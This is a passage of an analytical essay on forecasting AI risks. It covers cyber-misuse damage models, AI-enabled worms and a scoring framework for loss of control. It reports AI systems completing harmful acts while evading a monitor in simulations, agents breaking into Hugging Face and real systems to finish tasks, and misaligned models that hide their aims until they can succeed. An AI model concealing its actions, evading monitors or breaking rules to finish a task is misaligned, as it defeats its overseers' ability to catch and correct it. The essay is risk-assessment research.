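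Cyberattacks happen often enough that researchers can start from data on past attacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by powerful states. Nine of its 20 authors worked at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

For each kind of attack, researchers have estimated the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance of success and the damage per success, then multiplied these to get the expected damage per year. In an invented example, 100 groups that each make 50 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success would cause $50 million of damage a year. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the total would be about $253 million, roughly five times as much. Moderate increases in all four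 factors can therefore raise expected damage more than a large increase in one.

The calculation takes six steps:

1. Choose representative kinds of attack.
2. Break each attack into its factors and the stages that must succeed, such as gaining access to a network.
3. Estimate the damage without useful AI from past attacks and expert review.
4. Choose tests that indicate how capable an AI system is.
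5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a system that could solve a test problem of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

Step 5 is the weakest step. Murray and colleagues used two tests, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws, but neither measures how well a model can trick an employee into revealing a password. The experts had to guess what success on these tests would mean for a real attack.

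The work was also demanding. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. These nine answered questions about one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, then discussed their answers and gave new ones. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five fictional experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

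In this Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from the range that expert considered plausible, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a range of possible damage instead of a single number.

The estimates ranged widely. For ransomware against small businesses, the human experts' estimates of the added risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts'. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of success at each stage, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers. These quantities are multiplied together, so if three of them are each 70% lower, the product is about 37 times lower. The average of the human experts' simulated outcomes was also above the 75th percentile, because a few very bad outcomes raised it substantially.

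The best AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase in amateur phishing. Expected damage fell in the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation, that AI might mislead or slow down skilled attackers, is possible. But their ranges were also narrower than those in the original data, which lowered the average for reasons unrelated to AI.

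Murray and colleagues warn that their results are not a forecast and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They also assume that attackers can use everything the AI system is capable of, so their models don't estimate how much risk remains after a developer adds safeguards. The models may be most useful for locating disagreements. For example, two experts whose estimates of total damage differ tenfold can find out whether they disagree about how many people will attack or how often the attacks will succeed.

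### From more cybercrime to a catastrophe

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, looks at a rarer and more destructive kind of attack. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. The main bottleneck, according to GovAI, is finding flaws that let a worm take control of widely used software without the user doing anything.

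GovAI surveyed a small group of cybersecurity experts and strong forecasters about what would happen if AI made this ability widely available. In that scenario, their median probability of at least one worm attack costing $10 billion or more in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage over the year rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. They disagreed about which safeguards and release policies would reduce the risk most, so a developer could not have decided what to do from the estimates alone, even if the respondents had agreed on them.

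The damage also depends on who can use the model. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the expected damage by a number that depends on how the company releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the company's servers, lower for restricted access, and can be higher for open weights. If a model would add $2 billion of damage a year with public access, it would add $400 million with restricted access at a value of 0.2, or $6 billion with open weights at a value of 3. These values are invented, and Anterola and colleagues describe their own as illustrative too. But a forecast for a given level of capability is incomplete unless it includes how people will get access.

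Even the damage cybercrime does without AI is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that it costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. If AI increased this by 1%, the added cost would range from $1 billion to $10 billion, and uncertainty about the 1% would widen that range.

Cybercrime could be very costly without any single catastrophic event. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that cybercrime causes harm through many separate incidents, whereas companies' safety frameworks usually focus on a single large one. California's law has the same gap because it counts only single incidents.

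Anterola and colleagues concluded that there was too little evidence on biological weapons to set even a minimum threshold based on expected harm. Participants in the epidemic forecasts still gave a number, because they could rely on judgment where they lacked data.

### Predicting loss of control

Nobody can calculate a baseline for loss of control from past cases. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, instead tried to predict which models would misbehave in simulations. They argue that a model must have a misaligned motive, the ability to do harm and the ability to evade monitoring, and they combine these into a score:

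loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Each factor is scored from 0 to 1, and the three scores are multiplied. A model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5 would get 0.12 overall, and halving its score for evading monitoring would halve the total. The researchers measured 13 aspects of the three factors, such as self-preservation, cyber skill and deception, using 29 sets of tests.

They then put 13 models through 400 simulated cases in which a model could do something harmful and hide it. A case counted as a failure only if the model completed the harmful act and a separate AI monitor missed it. Across the 13 models, the score had a correlation of 0.84 with the failure rate and accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. It was less good at predicting how a particular model would do in a particular scenario, with a correlation of 0.57, which accounted for only 32%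 of the variation.

Thirteen models is a small sample. By a standard formula, the 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The formula treats the models as independent, but five of them belong to Alibaba's Qwen family.

A larger problem is that the researchers built each scenario from the same aspects that the score measures. The correlation is evidence that short tests of, for example, deception and cyber skill help predict what a model does in a longer task that calls for both, but not that these are the abilities and motives that would matter in a real loss of control. Some of the instructions also encouraged or told the model to carry out the harmful act. A model that complied may have been too obedient, which looks more like misuse than misalignment.

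Some of the tests of motive are also questionable. One counts asking a user to clarify an ambiguous request as a sign of curiosity, which raises the score for misaligned motive, even though users would often want the model to ask.

The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but a score of 0.17 doesn't mean a 17% chance of losing control. That chance would also depend on what the model can access, how many copies are running and how well its developer monitors them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their method only in contained simulations, because a real loss of control might be too late to stop by the time it was fully visible.

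The results suggest that capability alone is a poor guide to risk. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were similarly capable, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often. In another experiment, retraining a Qwen model on the motives where it had scored worst reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25%. The rate fell to 22% when the researchers also told the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect. If real models behave similarly, a forecast based only on capability would miss much of what determines the risk.

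### Dual-use research in the forecasts

None of these estimates isolates the risk from dual-use research. The second epidemic survey comes closest because its definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidents such as laboratory leaks. An attack using a method from a published vaccine study would also count. But forecasters gave one number for all human-caused outbreaks, so the survey doesn't show how much of the 0.3% they attributed to weapons programmes, lone attackers or ordinary research.

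Comparing people with and without AI can also hide this risk. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a task using the internet and 10% can with a model. A laboratory then uses AI to invent a simpler method and publishes it, and the rates rise to 20% and 40%. The model's uplift is still twofold, but four times as many people in each group now succeed. When the survey asked forecasters to imagine a fivefold uplift, it kept the success rate without AI at 5%, which rules out a rise in that rate.

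For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues propose measuring the normal rate of AI progress and checking whether a new model breaks the trend, instead of estimating harm. They take this approach because faster AI research could worsen many risks and has no single route to harm. A similar approach might work in biology, where researchers could track the skill, time and money needed to do certain dangerous kinds of work using only published methods. This would show that forecasters needed to raise their baseline, though not who was responsible for the change.

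### Does misuse come first?

A common argument is that misuse will cause serious harm before misalignment does because it requires less of the model. The model has to be competent, but a person supplies the intent and can make up for its shortcomings by choosing a target, buying materials or noticing wrong answers. A misaligned model needs its own aim and has to pursue it with little help and avoid being stopped. In Huang and colleagues' formula, a very low score on any one factor keeps the total low.

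*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) finds that misuse and crime are among the risks already more pronounced in both models' capabilities and actual incidents, with strong evidence of cyberattacks and fraud. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that a major AI-assisted biological attack "may be possible within months or years".

A long record of fraud is little evidence of which pathway will cause the first catastrophe, and an attack that is possible may still be very unlikely. It also matters who gets the most capable models first. Developers use new models internally before releasing them, and some models, like Anthropic's Model 2, are never released. An outsider who wants to misuse such a model has to steal it or wait for an equivalent. A misaligned model could cause harm while the developer is using it internally, possibly in a test with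 its filters turned off.

A misaligned model could cause mass death without wanting to. The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to understand a scoring system. Few people want to kill thousands of strangers, but a company may run thousands of copies of a model that will break rules to finish a task. The case for expecting harm from misuse before harm from misalignment weakens as companies restrict public access while giving their own models more freedom.

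The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes biological weapons and cyberattacks as malicious use, and loss of control as a malfunction, alongside ordinary reliability problems. These categories group risks by cause and don't imply that any of them will reach a catastrophic scale before the others.

### Will there be a warning?

Another argument for prioritizing misalignment, even if misuse comes first, is that misuse tends to produce small cases people can learn from, as cybercrime does every day. A misaligned model might instead behave well until misbehaving would succeed. Mowshowitz expects such a tipping point, and Huang and colleagues make the related point that loss of control is fully observable only after it happens. If developers cannot recover from such a failure, they have to prepare for it before they have proof that it will happen.

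The reply is that rare catastrophes of any kind come with little warning. Anthropic says this about biological attacks, which are a form of misuse. The chance of a warning depends on how common smaller cases are relative to catastrophes. If both happen at random at a steady rate, and small cases are k times as common, the chance that a small case comes first is k ÷ (k + 1). With 1,000 small cyberattacks for every catastrophic one, a warning is almost certain. If visible but failed attempts to start a pandemic are as common as successful ones, the chance of a warning is 50%.

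Misalignment has produced small cases, including the incidents of summer 2026. The models involved made little effort to hide what they were doing, so these cases are good evidence about recklessness but poor evidence about a model that conceals its aims. Likewise, the authorities learn little about a secret state weapons programme from catching a clumsy amateur. Whether a danger can be seen in advance therefore depends more on concealment than on which pathway it belongs to.

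A developer that waits for small cases of harm before acting also needs to be confident that it would notice them. Anthropic, for example, discovered that its models had broken into real systems only when it searched its records months later.

### Reasons to doubt a catastrophe

Some researchers think the evidence for catastrophic harm is weak on every pathway. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on biological risks and found it new, often speculative, and limited in its methods and transparency. The 2025 laboratory trial addressed some of those limitations with a much stronger design, and it found no significant benefit from AI on its main measure. In the survey before the results came out, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.005% (1 in 20,000) or less.

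For cyberattacks, one doubt is whether the harm would reach a catastrophic scale. According to a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would have to cut off around 100 million people for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid. GovAI also considers it possible, but unconfirmed, that AI could help defenders enough to reduce cybercrime overall. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, because GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests.

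That last comparison is weak, because two models can be equally capable and both be dangerous. The power grid figure is more persuasive. Better hacking would not necessarily make an attack 10,000 times as disruptive, because the attacker would also have to keep the power off for days while operators tried to restore it.

Huang and colleagues themselves describe current misalignment scores as below a level that might enable loss of control. But nobody has matched the scores to real events, so we don't know where that level is. The doubters' case is strongest for the models people have already studied and weaker for the next ones, because forecasters have often underestimated new models' abilities.

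Disagreement this wide limits how the forecasts can be used. In the second epidemic survey, the middle half of the initial forecasts ranged from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100. Under a rule that allowed a risk of up to 1 in 1,000, the risk would be acceptable at the low end of that range and unacceptable at the high end. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* called AI risk estimates "highly unreliable" in 2024 and recommended using them to help set capability thresholds, but not as the sole basis for deciding whether to release a model. That recommendation still seems right for epidemics and loss of control. Estimates for common kinds of cybercrime have a better chance of becoming reliable enough for wider use, because researchers can compare predictions with losses every year.
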